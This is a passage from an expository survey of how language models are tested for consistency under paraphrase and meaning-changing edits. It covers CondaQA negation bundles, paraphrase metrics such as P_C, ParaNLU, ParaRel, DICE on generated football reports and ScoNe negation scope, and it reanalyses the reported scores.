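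A program that always answers "No", the most common gold answer, has an accuracy of 47.75%. Its bundle consistency is only 1.35% (about 19 of 1,402 bundles), but its paraphrase consistency is 51.50%, higher than its accuracy.

The reason is that a paraphrase edit keeps the gold answer. Let $q$ be the share of bundles in which the gold answer for the original passage is "No", and let $k$ be the share of those bundles in which the edited version also has the answer "No". A constant "No" passes a pair only if both gold answers are "No", so its score is

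$$q \times k$$

For paraphrases, $k = 1$ and the score is $q$, so 51.50% is the share of original passages with the answer "No". This is higher than 47.75% because "No" is less common among the edited passages taken together. The constant answer scores 16.48% on scope edits, so $k = 16.48/51.50 \approx 0.32$, and 8.71% on affirmative edits, so $k \approx 0.17$.

A program that picks "Yes" or "No" at random would pass about 25% of pairs of any type and about 6% of full bundles. A program that always gives the same answer would pass about 50% of paraphrase pairs but do worse than the random one on everything else. A paraphrase consistency of around 50% is therefore no evidence that a model has used the passage. If its bundle consistency is also low, the two scores together suggest that it gives much the same answer whatever the passage says.

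Ravichander and colleagues ran three more controls, training UnifiedQA-v2-Large without the passages. With only the question, it reached 52.32% accuracy and 11.80% bundle consistency. Adding the type of edit raised these scores to 53.85% and 12.44%, while adding the negation cue instead raised them to 56.79% and 14.89%. These modest gains over always answering "No" suggest that the questions reveal little about the answers, but the scores are still a better baseline than zero for judging models that see the passage. When trained on the full items, RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, scored 54.08% and 13.64%, slightly below the control with only the question and the cue.

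### The 2022 results

The table gives some of the original results, in percent. Few-shot prompts contained eight or nine worked examples, and zero-shot prompts contained none.

| Model | Set-up | Accuracy | Bundle consistency | Paraphrase | Scope | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No" | – | 47.75 | 1.35 | 51.50 | 16.48 | 8.71 |
| BERT-large | Trained on CondaQA | 46.3 | 2.20 | 44.21 | 14.76 | 12.35 |
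| GPT-3 | Few-shot | 52.42 | 5.22 | 48.94 | 23.31 | 20.31 |
| InstructGPT | Few-shot | 60.88 | 20.30 | 63.92 | 36.40 | 33.98 |
| InstructGPT, chain of thought | Few-shot | 66.28 | 27.28 | 64.27 | 45.08 | 44.91 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-11B | Zero-shot | 73.11 | 40.02 | 75.48 | 53.72 | 54.12 |
| UnifiedQA-v2-3B | Trained on CondaQA | 73.26 | 42.18 | 72.80 | 55.68 | 57.22 |
| People | – | 91.94 | 81.58 | 93.65 | 86.49 | 88.22 |

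The best model, UnifiedQA-v2-3B, has three billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on 20 question-answering datasets before Ravichander and colleagues trained it further on CondaQA. It scored 19 points below people in accuracy and 39 points below them in bundle consistency. The consistency gap is larger partly because a model must get four answers right instead of one. The 11-billion-parameter version did nearly as well without any training on CondaQA.

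The human scores have a built-in advantage. To calculate them, Ravichander and colleagues took each of the five people's answers in turn and compared it with the most common answer among the other four. But an item stayed in the test set only if at least four people agreed. If all five agree, the item scores 100%. If four agree, those four count as right and the fifth as wrong, and the item scores 80%. Leaving aside the "Don't know" items that the researchers restored, human accuracy could therefore not have come out below 80%, and 91.94% means that one person dissented on about two items in five. People would presumably score lower on the unfiltered questions. (The paper's introduction prints human accuracy as 91.49%, apparently with two digits swapped.)

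InstructGPT here is text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that the researchers queried in October 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. One of the researchers wrote the 45 sample explanations in a few hours. The prompting raised paraphrase consistency by less than half a point, scope consistency by 9 points and affirmative consistency by 11. This makes sense if reasoning helps a model work out what has changed, because a paraphrase doesn't change the answer. To save money, the researchers averaged the prompted models' scores over five separate portions of the test set, each with its own prompt examples. Bundle consistency with chain of thought had a standard deviation of 3.85 points across the portions, so its 7-point gain over plain InstructGPT is probably real, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

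InstructGPT without chain of thought was much less accurate on edits that change the facts. Its accuracy was 67.99% on original passages and 70.63% on paraphrases, but 53.37% on scope edits and 51.84% on affirmative edits. Affirmative edits had the lowest accuracy even though they remove the negation, which might be expected to make them the easiest.

UnifiedQA-v2-3B's accuracy, by contrast, varies little between versions, at 75.53% on originals, 74.23% on paraphrases, 69.42% on scope edits and 71.43% on affirmative edits. Its accuracy is only 5 points lower on scope edits than on paraphrases, yet its scope consistency is 17 points lower than its paraphrase consistency. When the model gets a paraphrase wrong, it has usually got the original wrong too. Its mistakes on scope edits are more often on questions it answered correctly for the original passage.

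### Where the best model went wrong

Ravichander and colleagues took the questions that UnifiedQA-v2-3B answered correctly for the original passage and checked its answers after the scope edit. The model was right 91.03% of the time when the edit left the gold answer unchanged, but 63.23% of the time when the edit changed it.

A model that always repeated its first answer would score 100% when the edit leaves the answer unchanged and 0% when the edit changes it, so UnifiedQA-v2-3B did notice many of the changes. But its 91.03% on the unchanged group is weak evidence that it understood the edits, since repeating the old answer is enough to be right there. Scope edits change the answer to about 70% of questions, so the scope score depends mostly on the harder group, where the answer changes. With the two rates weighted accordingly, the model stayed correct after about 71% of scope edits, compared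 with over 90% of paraphrases.

For affirmative edits, the researchers took 1,080 pairs in which undoing the negation changes the gold answer, and counted how often the model changed its answer too. It did so in 470 pairs (43.52%). They took this as a sign that models are sensitive to negation "to some extent", whereas earlier studies had found that BERT filled in the same word whether or not a sentence contained "not". In the other 610 pairs, the model gave the same answer to two questions with different gold answers, so at least one of its answers was wrong.

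The 43.52% figure does not quite fit the affirmative consistency in the table. The 1,080 pairs seem to come from the 1,402 bundles, because 1,080 is 77% of 1,402, close to the share of answers that affirmative edits change. If so, the model failed at least 610 bundles, and its affirmative consistency could be at most 56.5%, but the reported score is 57.22%. The question-only control has a similar problem. It never sees the passage, so it must give the same answer to both versions and could pass at most the 23% of bundles whose gold answer stays the same, but its reported affirmative consistency is 24.02%. Most likely, the pairs and the bundles are not exactly the same set, so the 43.52% is best treated as approximate.

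The test set contains 75 cues that never occur in the training data. On original passages, UnifiedQA-v2-3B scored 74.38% with these cues and 73.73% with familiar ones. The type of answer mattered more than whether the cue was familiar. The smaller UnifiedQA-v2-Large did best when the answer was "No" and almost never answered "Don't know".

### Scores since 2022

The 40-point gap to human consistency applies to models from 2022, not those of 2026. Current performance is hard to determine because Hugging Face lists no official leaderboard for CondaQA, and later scores are scattered across papers that use different prompts and training settings.

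Those settings can matter a great deal. RoBERTa-large had a bundle consistency of 13.64% and an accuracy of 54.08% in the original paper. Rezaei and Blanco trained the same model on the same data in 2025 and got 29.6% and 64.9%. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, September 2026) reported 12.7% and 54.1%, close to the original results. Both later studies had searched for good training settings, and Blanco worked on both. The 16-point difference in consistency between the original and 2025 results is larger than most improvements reported on this dataset, so comparisons are safest within a single paper.

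Gill and colleagues still provide the most useful results for large models. Their best score on the human-written bundles was 51.2%, from Llama-3.3-70B (released in December 2024). That is 9 points above the best 2022 result and still 30 points below the human score, although the selection of test items differed.

The newest scores are only for small models. Tan and Blanco tested models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters zero-shot on CondaQA, then checked whether extra training on negation would help. The table lists their scores from before that training alongside two from 2022.

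| Model | Year of test | Accuracy (%) | Bundle consistency (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Scope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "No" | 2022 | 47.75 | 1.35 | 51.50 | 16.48 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 2026 | 49.6 | 3.8 | 47.0 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2026 | 48.6 | 2.1 | 52.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2026 | 58.9 | 14.8 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 2022 | 54.00 | 16.32 | 55.54 | 29.87 |

Llama 3.2 1B scores within about one point of always answering "No" on every metric in the table. Its answers can hardly depend on the negation, though it may not say "No" every time. The 3B model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scores about the same as InstructGPT did zero-shot in 2022.

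Rare cues seem to be harder for the small models than they were for UnifiedQA-v2-3B. When Tan and Blanco sorted the test items by how common their cue is, the bundle consistency of Llama 3.2 3B fell steadily from 16.1% for the most common quarter of cues to 8.0% for the rarest. The rarest group probably has only about 50 bundles, since all its bundle scores are multiples of 2%, so 8.0% would be about four consistent bundles.

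There appear to be no published CondaQA scores for the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether they match people. They have probably narrowed the gap, given how much models have improved in other areas since Llama-3.3-70B. But negation still caused errors in October 2026, when *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reported results on a different benchmark that pairs questions with their negations. The models, which included closed commercial ones, changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time when a question was negated.

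## What does consistency across paraphrases show?

CondaQA has only one paraphrase edit per passage, and a model that always answers "No" passes about half of those pairs. With many rewordings of each item, researchers can measure how much a model's accuracy depends on the wording a benchmark's writers happened to choose. Several metrics do this, and they can give very different scores to the same answers.

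### Four scores for the same answers

Bundle consistency is the strictest of the four scores. Agreement ignores whether the answers are right.

The share of the most common answer also ignores correctness. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, calculate it for each question $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

where $n_i(y)$ is the number of times the model gives answer $y$ and $N_i$ is the number of rewordings.

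The fourth score, $P_C$, comes from *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024). It is the probability that a model's answers to two paraphrases of a problem are both right or both wrong.

Suppose the question is what time the west wing of the museum opened, the gold answer is "nine", and each model sees four wordings.

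| Answers to the four wordings | All correct? | Agreement | Share of the most common answer | $P_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine, nine, nine, nine | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| nine, nine, nine, ten | No | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| ten, ten, ten, ten | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ten, eleven, noon, one | No | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the last row, the model's four answers contradict one another, but $P_C$ is still perfect because all four are wrong. This can't happen on a yes/no question, where two wrong answers must be the same. $P_C$ is therefore a good substitute for agreement on two-way questions but a poor one on open questions.

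### Deriving $P_C$

Srikanth and colleagues call a bundle of paraphrases a bucket. Let $t$ be the accuracy within one bundle, so $t = 0.75$ if the model gets three of the four wordings right. Pick two wordings from the bundle at random. The model gets both right with probability $t^2$ and both wrong with probability $(1-t)^2$. Averaging over all bundles gives

$$P_C = E[t^2] + E[(1-t)^2]$$

Since $t^2 + (1-t)^2 = 1 - 2t + 2t^2$, this is the same as

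$$P_C = 1 - 2E[t(1-t)]$$

Here $t(1-t)$ is the chance that the model gets the first wording right and the second wrong, and the factor of 2 accounts for the opposite case.

Three models with 80% accuracy can have very different values of $P_C$. A model that gets 80% of the wordings right in every bundle has a $P_C$ of $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. A model that gets 80% of the bundles entirely right and the rest entirely wrong has a $P_C$ of 1. A model that gets half the bundles entirely right and 60% of the wordings right in each of the others has a $P_C$ of 0.76.

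The first of these is the lowest possible value at 80% accuracy. For a model with overall accuracy $A$, $P_C$ is at least $1 - 2A(1-A)$. This minimum is 0.50 at 50% accuracy and 0.905 at 95%, so a $P_C$ of 0.91 would be impressive at 50% accuracy but close to the worst possible result at 95%.

To allow for this, Srikanth and colleagues also ask what share of the variation in correctness comes from wording. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of these scores over all wordings of all problems is $A(1-A)$, and it splits into two parts:

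$$A(1-A) = E[t(1-t)] + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

$E[t(1-t)]$ is the variation within bundles, where only the wording changes, and $\mathrm{Var}(t)$ is the variation between bundles, where some problems are harder than others. The share due to paraphrasing is the within-bundle variation divided by the total. At 80% accuracy the total is 0.16, so the share is 100% for the model with a $P_C$ of 0.68, 75% for the one with 0.76, and zero for the one with 1.

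The formula has a small upward bias because the two wordings are drawn independently, so a wording is sometimes paired with itself and always matches. This is why the second row of the table above has a $P_C$ of 0.63 but an agreement of 0.50. With eight wordings per bundle, the formula understates disagreement by one eighth.

### ParaNLU: human paraphrases of inference problems

Srikanth and colleagues applied $P_C$ to ParaNLU, a set of 7,782 usable paraphrases that crowd workers wrote for 1,000 existing problems. ParaNLU tests inference from a sentence or two rather than the reading of passages.

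The problems come in two kinds. In defeasible inference, a model decides whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, if a woman is throwing a bowling ball, the conclusion that she is getting a strike becomes less likely when we learn that the ball fell in the gutter. In abductive inference, the model chooses which of two events better explains how a short story got from its beginning to its end.

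The workers reworded only the new sentence or the two candidate events. They could change the meaning slightly as long as the problem and its answer stayed the same, so "The man saved 10% with a coupon" counted as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount". One of the researchers checked every paraphrase. On a sample of 100, agreement among four checkers was high (a kappa of 0.81).

The table shows results on the 250 defeasible problems based on SNLI. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

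| Model | Accuracy on paraphrases (%) | $P_C$ (%) | Lowest possible $P_C$ at that accuracy (%) | Share of variation due to paraphrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6 | 80.9 | 50.1 | 38 |
| BiLSTM | 60.4 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 54 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 38 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 80.5 | 84.1 | 68.6 | 51 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3 | 88.0 | 50.0 | 24 |

The bag-of-words model uses only which words and short phrases occur, and the BiLSTM is an older kind of neural network. All the models were trained on the task except GPT-3 Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, which was given 36 examples in its prompt.

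RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but wording accounted for more than a third of the variation in whether it was right. For Curie, wording accounted for only 24%, but its accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. It probably gave the same label to most problems regardless of their content. On abductive problems, the bag-of-words model and the BiLSTM both had a $P_C$ of exactly 100% with accuracy near 52%, almost certainly because they always chose the same option. When Srikanth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 5% or less of the available examples, it was highly consistent because it gave the same answer to every problem. Its consistency fell with more training examples, as it began to distinguish between problems.

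The researchers reweighted the accuracy and $P_C$ figures in the table to match the original test set. They had sampled evenly across RoBERTa's levels of confidence in the right answer to get a mix of easy and hard problems, and RoBERTa's accuracy on that sample was only 53.8%. RoBERTa is confident and right on most of the original test set, so its reweighted scores probably depend heavily on the 25 or so problems in the highest confidence band.

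Annotation artifacts did not account for the inconsistency, because RoBERTa was also often inconsistent on problems without a likely artifact. The researchers split the problems by whether a model could predict the label from the new sentence alone, which would suggest an artifact. On the SNLI problems, RoBERTa's $P_C$ was 91.4% with a likely artifact and 84.0% without one. On the two other sets of defeasible problems, the gap was under three points.

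Consistency also depended on whether people or programs wrote the paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues had two programs, one a GPT-3 model, write 7,295 more paraphrases, and RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human ones in three of the four sets. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. Nearly all later studies of rewording use machine-written paraphrases, which may make models look more consistent than they would be with real users.

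### Paraphrased facts, with and without passages

Elazar and colleagues measured agreement on ParaRel, a benchmark with 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as where somebody was born. Its fill-in-the-blank items have no passage, so they test what a model remembers. To make the task easier, the researchers limited the model to the possible answers for each relation.

BERT-large completed 48.1% of the facts correctly in the standard wording and 29.5% correctly in every wording. A baseline that always gives the most common answer scored 23.1% on both measures, so BERT-large's lead fell from 25 points to about 6 when every wording had to be right. Its agreement over all pairs of wordings was 61.1%. For facts it got right in at least one wording, agreement was 65.2%, compared with 48.1% for those it never got right.

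Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, cleaned up ParaRel and tested larger models. The original had treated some items with several right answers as having only one. For example, it listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the same games console. LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, improved only slightly with size. From 7 to 65 billion parameters, agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.71 and the all-correct score from 0.36 to 0.43.

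Giving models passages to read improved consistency more than making them larger did. Atlas is a model that looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers. Its base version, with only 330 million parameters, had an agreement of 0.60 without passages and 0.74 with 20 passages per query, and its all-correct score rose from 0.24 to 0.42. Some of the difference may arise because Atlas was not trained to work without passages. Still, having a text to read apparently makes answers depend less on how the question is phrased, so tests without passages may overstate how unstable models are in reading comprehension.

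Hagström and colleagues also found that some of the inconsistency came from the test. Agreement was lower for awkward patterns, such as one that has a person dying "at Edinburgh", and for relations with overlapping answers, where "Glasgow" and "Scotland" could both be a birthplace but only one is scored as correct.

### Reworded passages

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) reworded the passage and kept the question. They traced passages from nine reading-comprehension datasets to their source Wikipedia articles and replaced them with versions from the articles' edit histories. They kept a new passage only if it still contained the gold answer to at least one question.

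Sixteen older models trained on SQuAD lost at most 1.5% of their score. The researchers then collected the questions these models failed on and tested newer models on them. On one set of 234 such questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9%.

That 7-point drop is weak evidence that GPT-4o misreads reworded passages. Real Wikipedia edits include factual updates and vandalism as well as rewording, and a search for edits that cause errors will also find edits that invalidate the question. When people checked 210 of the SQuAD edits that had caused an error in an older model, they judged 86% valid. If about 14% of the 234 questions are also invalid, that alone could explain the whole drop.

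Thirteen open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters lost an average of 3.9% of their score on BoolQ, 4.7% on HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several paragraphs) and 22.2% on DROP. The DROP figure needs particular caution because many DROP answers come from counting or subtracting, so editing a number can change the right answer even if the old one still appears in the text. Nobody checked whether the edits were valid on datasets other than SQuAD.

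Wu and colleagues compared total scores before and after the edits and did not score bundles. Some edits also turned wrong answers into right ones, so the net losses understate how many answers changed.

### How often recent models change their answers

The largest recent studies test individual questions in many wordings, but without reading passages. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks discarded those that seemed to change the meaning.

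Overall accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but this hid many changes on individual questions. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the GSM8K questions right in the original wording and 93.6% by majority vote over all the wordings. Yet it gave conflicting answers to 15% of the questions, so at least one answer to each of those was wrong.

The study graded answers to the factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and its looser definition of a change counted any difference in grade. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open-weight model, got a different grade on the original wording than on the majority of wordings for 21.8% of SimpleQA questions. But it answered only about 1% of those questions correctly either way, so nearly all the changes were between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

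On GSM8K, all 13 models had lower average accuracy across the wordings than on the original questions, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. The weakest models lost about as much as the strongest. One explanation is that the models had seen the original questions during training. Another is that some rewordings had lost information needed for the calculation, which would lower every model's accuracy.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 follow-up by the same group, sorts questions by $t$, the accuracy within each bundle, which also gives $P_C$. The three groups are questions a model always gets right ($t = 1$), those it never gets right ($t = 0$), and brittle ones in between. It tested 18 to 21 models on each benchmark, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU (a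 multiple-choice test of general knowledge), and 20% to 24% on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a test of calling software tools. The newest model named in the study, GPT-5.4-Mini, is well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ widely in how consistently they answer different wordings of a question. On MMLU, the average accuracies of LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B over all wordings were within 0.1 points of each other. But LLaMA-3 was 10.0 points more likely to get five random wordings of a question all right, and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one of the five right. LLaMA-3 is therefore the safer choice if nobody will check the answers, while LLaMA-3.1 is better if a user can detect a wrong answer and ask again.

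Reasoning before answering did not reliably improve consistency. When Faghih and colleagues turned on the "thinking" mode of six Qwen3 models, the share of GSM8K questions the models always got right rose by more than their accuracy did. On MMLU, that share fell by an average of 10.9 points, while accuracy fell by 3.0.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers even to identical questions. To separate this from the effect of wording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and collected five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed on correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. This supports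 treating most variation within a bundle as an effect of wording, though a few percentage points of it would occur even if the wording didn't change.

Studies that look for difficult cases find more failures. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, each in three wordings, with eight orders of the options for each wording. Choi kept only questions where Llama-3.1-8B got all eight orders right for one or two of the wordings but not for all three. This kind of inconsistency affected 10,274 of the original 31,610 questions, or about a third.

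Choi's score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation in accuracy between wordings. On general-knowledge questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.428 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.186, which correspond to standard deviations of about 9 and 22 points. Llama scored poorly partly because the benchmark consists of questions on which it had been inconsistent. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a program to write paraphrases that cause errors, using one small model as the target. Other, larger models failed less often on any single paraphrase, but some wordings still caused errors.

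Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, found less variation when models answered multiple-choice questions that they had written themselves. Each question had an original and three paraphrases, and the score was

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct answers} - 1}{\text{number of answers}}$$

Averages ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With four answers per question, any disagreement lowers a question's score by at least 0.25, so Claude's average of 0.97 means it was inconsistent on at most 12% of its questions. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro give the lowest possible score as 0, but four different answers score 0.25. The ranking of the models is not very meaningful, because each model was tested on questions it had generated itself.

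### Changing the answer options

Another way to check consistency on multiple-choice questions is to change only the options. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, did this for 1,273 medical exam questions with five options. They shuffled the options, replaced wrong ones with "none of the above", and paired the right answer with a single wrong one. This gave 26 variants per question, all with the same correct answer.

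GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at least 10 points when it had to get every variant right. MedLlama3, a much smaller medical model, had scored close to GPT-4o on the original questions, but its accuracy fell by over 50 points. (This follows from Cavalin and colleagues' formula, since they report an adjusted score for MedLlama3 that is less than half its accuracy.) Most of the variants had fewer options than the original or included a plainly weaker option, so they should have been easier. A model that knew the answer should rarely fail these easier variants, so failing one is stronger evidence of unreliable knowledge than failing a reworded question.

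Kamal and colleagues compared changes to the options with changes to the wording of the instructions, using four model families and six datasets. The most common answer made up 91.3% of answers when the instructions were paraphrased and 40.7% when the options were reordered. On the three datasets that have correct answers, it made up 48.5% when the options were reordered.

That last number is surprisingly low. A question's most common answer must be at least as frequent as its right answer, so average accuracy on the reordered questions can't have been above 48.5%. Models of this kind normally do much better than that on MMLU and ARC, two of the three datasets. The scoring may have compared the letters the models chose instead of the options those letters stood for. If so, a model that correctly changed its answer from B to D when the right option moved would count as inconsistent. The large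 gap between rewording and reordering is therefore less certain than it appears from the statistics.

### Faulty paraphrases and stable errors

Paraphrases can be faulty, just as contrast-set edits can. One ParaNLU problem asks whether the sentence "You are too lazy to get out of bed" counts for or against the claim that it's fine to cancel a job interview. One worker's paraphrase said that you're feeling sick and can't get up, which is a much better reason to cancel. The checkers rejected it, but automatic checks may miss such changes.

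Such errors add up within a bundle here too. In the October study by Faghih and colleagues, people agreed with the automatic checks on 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs. If every disagreement were a bad paraphrase that had slipped through, and the errors were independent, between 15% and 22% of bundles with eight paraphrases would contain at least one. The brittle share on GSM8K was not much higher. This estimate is pessimistic because a small shift in meaning often leaves the answer unchanged, and some of the disagreements would have been good paraphrases that the checks rejected. But it's still a reason to prefer $P_C$ or the share of the most common answer when nobody has checked the paraphrases by hand, because one bad paraphrase among eight lowers those scores only a little instead of failing the whole bundle.

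A model can also look stable because it declines to answer. In the July study by Faghih and colleagues, LLaMA-3.1 8B got 0.9% of the SimpleQA questions right and received mixed grades on only 4.2% of them. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right but received mixed grades on 29.7%, about seven times as many. On a subset of the same questions, LLaMA declined to answer 95.3% of the time.

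## Do models change their answers when an edit changes the meaning?

A model can score well on agreement across paraphrases by repeating the same answer, even if it ignores the passage. An edit that changes the gold answer can reveal this, because a model that gives the same answer before and after the edit must be wrong at least once.

### Why a metric needs both kinds of edit

A model's stability is the share of meaning-preserving edits after which it keeps its answer, and its sensitivity is the share of answer-changing edits after which it gives a different one. Either rate is easy to maximise alone. A model that always answers "No" has 100% stability and zero sensitivity, and one that switches between "Yes" and "No" whenever any word changes has zero stability and 100% sensitivity.

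Suppose a model changes its answer with probability $r$ after any edit, regardless of what the edit did. Its stability is $1 - r$ and its sensitivity is $r$, so the two always add up to 1. Only a sum above 1 is evidence that a model distinguishes edits that matter from edits that don't. A model with 95% stability and 5% sensitivity shows no such ability, while one with 80% stability and 60% sensitivity shows some. On CondaQA's scope edits, UnifiedQA-v2-3B had a stability of roughly 91% and a sensitivity of roughly 63%, which add up to about 1.54.

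*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is written as a prefix and as the word "not". A model might therefore respond correctly to "not likely" but miss "unlikely", so it makes sense to test each change of meaning in several wordings.

### Football reports that differ by a few words

In an early test of sensitivity, *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) used a program to generate six-sentence reports of fictional football matches. They then changed the sentence that contained the answer by inserting words such as "almost", "couldn't", "was prevented from" and "lacked the nerve to", all of which mean that the event didn't happen.

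The models they wanted to test had been trained on other datasets, mostly questions about Wikipedia articles, and might never have had to compare the distances of two goals. A wrong answer about an altered report might therefore have nothing to do with the word "almost". To separate the two causes, they paired each altered report with the original and with a control that left out the altered sentence. In the example below, the question is who scored the farthest goal, and in a later sentence Amanda Collins scores from 23 metres.

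| Version | Sentence about Naomi Daniel | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | She curled in a goal from 26 metres | Naomi Daniel |
| Altered | She *almost* curled in a goal from 26 metres | Amanda Collins |
| Control | Deleted | Amanda Collins |

A model that gets the original and the control right can evidently read such reports and compare distances. If it then fails on the altered version, the insertion is the likely cause. The score, which they call domain-independent consistency evaluation (DICE), counts only the triples where the model passed the other two:

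$$\text{DICE} = \frac{|\mathcal{B}^+ \cap \mathcal{I}^+ \cap \mathcal{C}^+|}{|\mathcal{B}^+ \cap \mathcal{C}^+|}$$

Here $\mathcal{B}^+$, $\mathcal{I}^+$ and $\mathcal{C}^+$ are the triples whose original, altered and control versions the model answered correctly. Suppose a model gets the original and the control right in 500 of 1,000 triples, and the altered version right in 95 of those 500. Its DICE score is 19%, while its bundle consistency is 9.5%. The drawback of this correction is that a model that does badly on football reports has a small denominator, which makes its score noisy.

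Schlegel and colleagues trained 12 kinds of model on each of four datasets and tested them on 4,200 triples. The average DICE score was 19% and the best was 40%. Picking a name or number at random scored 5%, and people answered correctly on 87% of a sample of 100 altered reports. The largest version of ALBERT, a 2019 language model, had an F1 of 94.4 on SQuAD but a DICE score of 29%. Larger models did better, and size raised DICE scores much more than scores on the ordinary benchmarks. The largest ALBERT's average F1 was 13% higher than a small ALBERT's, and its average DICE score was 93% higher.

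In 82% of the failures, the model gave the answer to the original report. It had ignored the insertion, since a confused model would more often have named a third player. The training data may explain this. The researchers checked 647 training questions in which "almost" or a similar adverb appeared near the gold answer, and the adverb affected the answer in only one. A model could ignore such words throughout training and lose almost no accuracy.

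The triple tests only sensitivity, though. None of its versions adds a harmless word, such as "neatly" before "curled in", so a model that ignores any goal with an extra word before the verb would pass.

### Moving the scope of a negation

The football insertions all add words, which a model could learn to spot. The task is harder when the words stay the same. Compare:

- The guide who was not on duty was in the gallery.
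- The guide who was on duty was not in the gallery.

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence that its cue, such as "not", affects. In "The guide who was not on duty was in the gallery", the cue negates being on duty. In "The guide who was on duty was not in the gallery", it negates being in the gallery. The answer to "Was the guide in the gallery?" is therefore "Yes" for the first sentence and "No" for the second. Both sentences contain the same eleven words, so a model that only registers which words occur, or how many cues there are, has to give the same answer to both.

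One way to test this is to have a model mark the scope of the negation, for instance with square brackets, as *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) does. But a model could mark the scope correctly and still not use it when answering.

*ScoNe* (2023) tests whether models account for the scope of negation. In its main dataset, ScoNe-NLI, a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Each bundle has six items: one with no negation; two with one negation, which affects the answer in one item but not the other; and three with two negations, of which none, one or both affect the answer. When both do, they cancel out, as in "it is not true that the guide was not in the gallery". Two of the six items have a different answer from the one without negation, so a rule that ignores negation gets four right (67%).

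Most of the published scores look poor against that baseline. All the model scores in this table come from Tan and Blanco, who measured most of them in 2026 and took the InstructGPT figure from the original study.

| Model | Accuracy on ScoNe-NLI (%) |
|---|---|
| Rule that ignores negation | 67 |
| BERT-large, trained on SNLI | 62.8 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on SNLI | 64.4 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), zero-shot | 64.0 |
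| Llama 3.2 1B, zero-shot | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, zero-shot | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after extra training on negation | 64.4 |

InstructGPT reached 82% in another set-up, but it scored 43% to 69% on items where a single negation takes scope, so most of its errors were on items that a model gets wrong if it ignores negation. It did well when the same reasoning was presented as a short story to complete, which suggests that part of the difficulty was the task format. BERT and RoBERTa exceed 99% when trained on ScoNe's own examples.

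The two models trained on SNLI also both had 6.0% accuracy on NMoNLI, a related test built around negation. This is far below random guessing. A model that scores this low must be following some rule that negation reverses, and it is probably ignoring the "not".

Some recent small models handle simple cases almost perfectly. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (November 2026), Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues gave models one or three short statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim to label as true, false or impossible to determine. They then added or removed a negation, either in the statement that bore on the claim or in an irrelevant one, which tests sensitivity and stability with the same kind of edit. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was right 98.9% of the time with three statements, and it kept its answer after 98.9% of the edits to irrelevant statements.

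Not every model of that size can do this. Four of the seven that Doan and colleagues tried scored below 60% when the claim was about an event the statement didn't mention. The sentences were also far simpler than a Wikipedia passage.

### Negating the question

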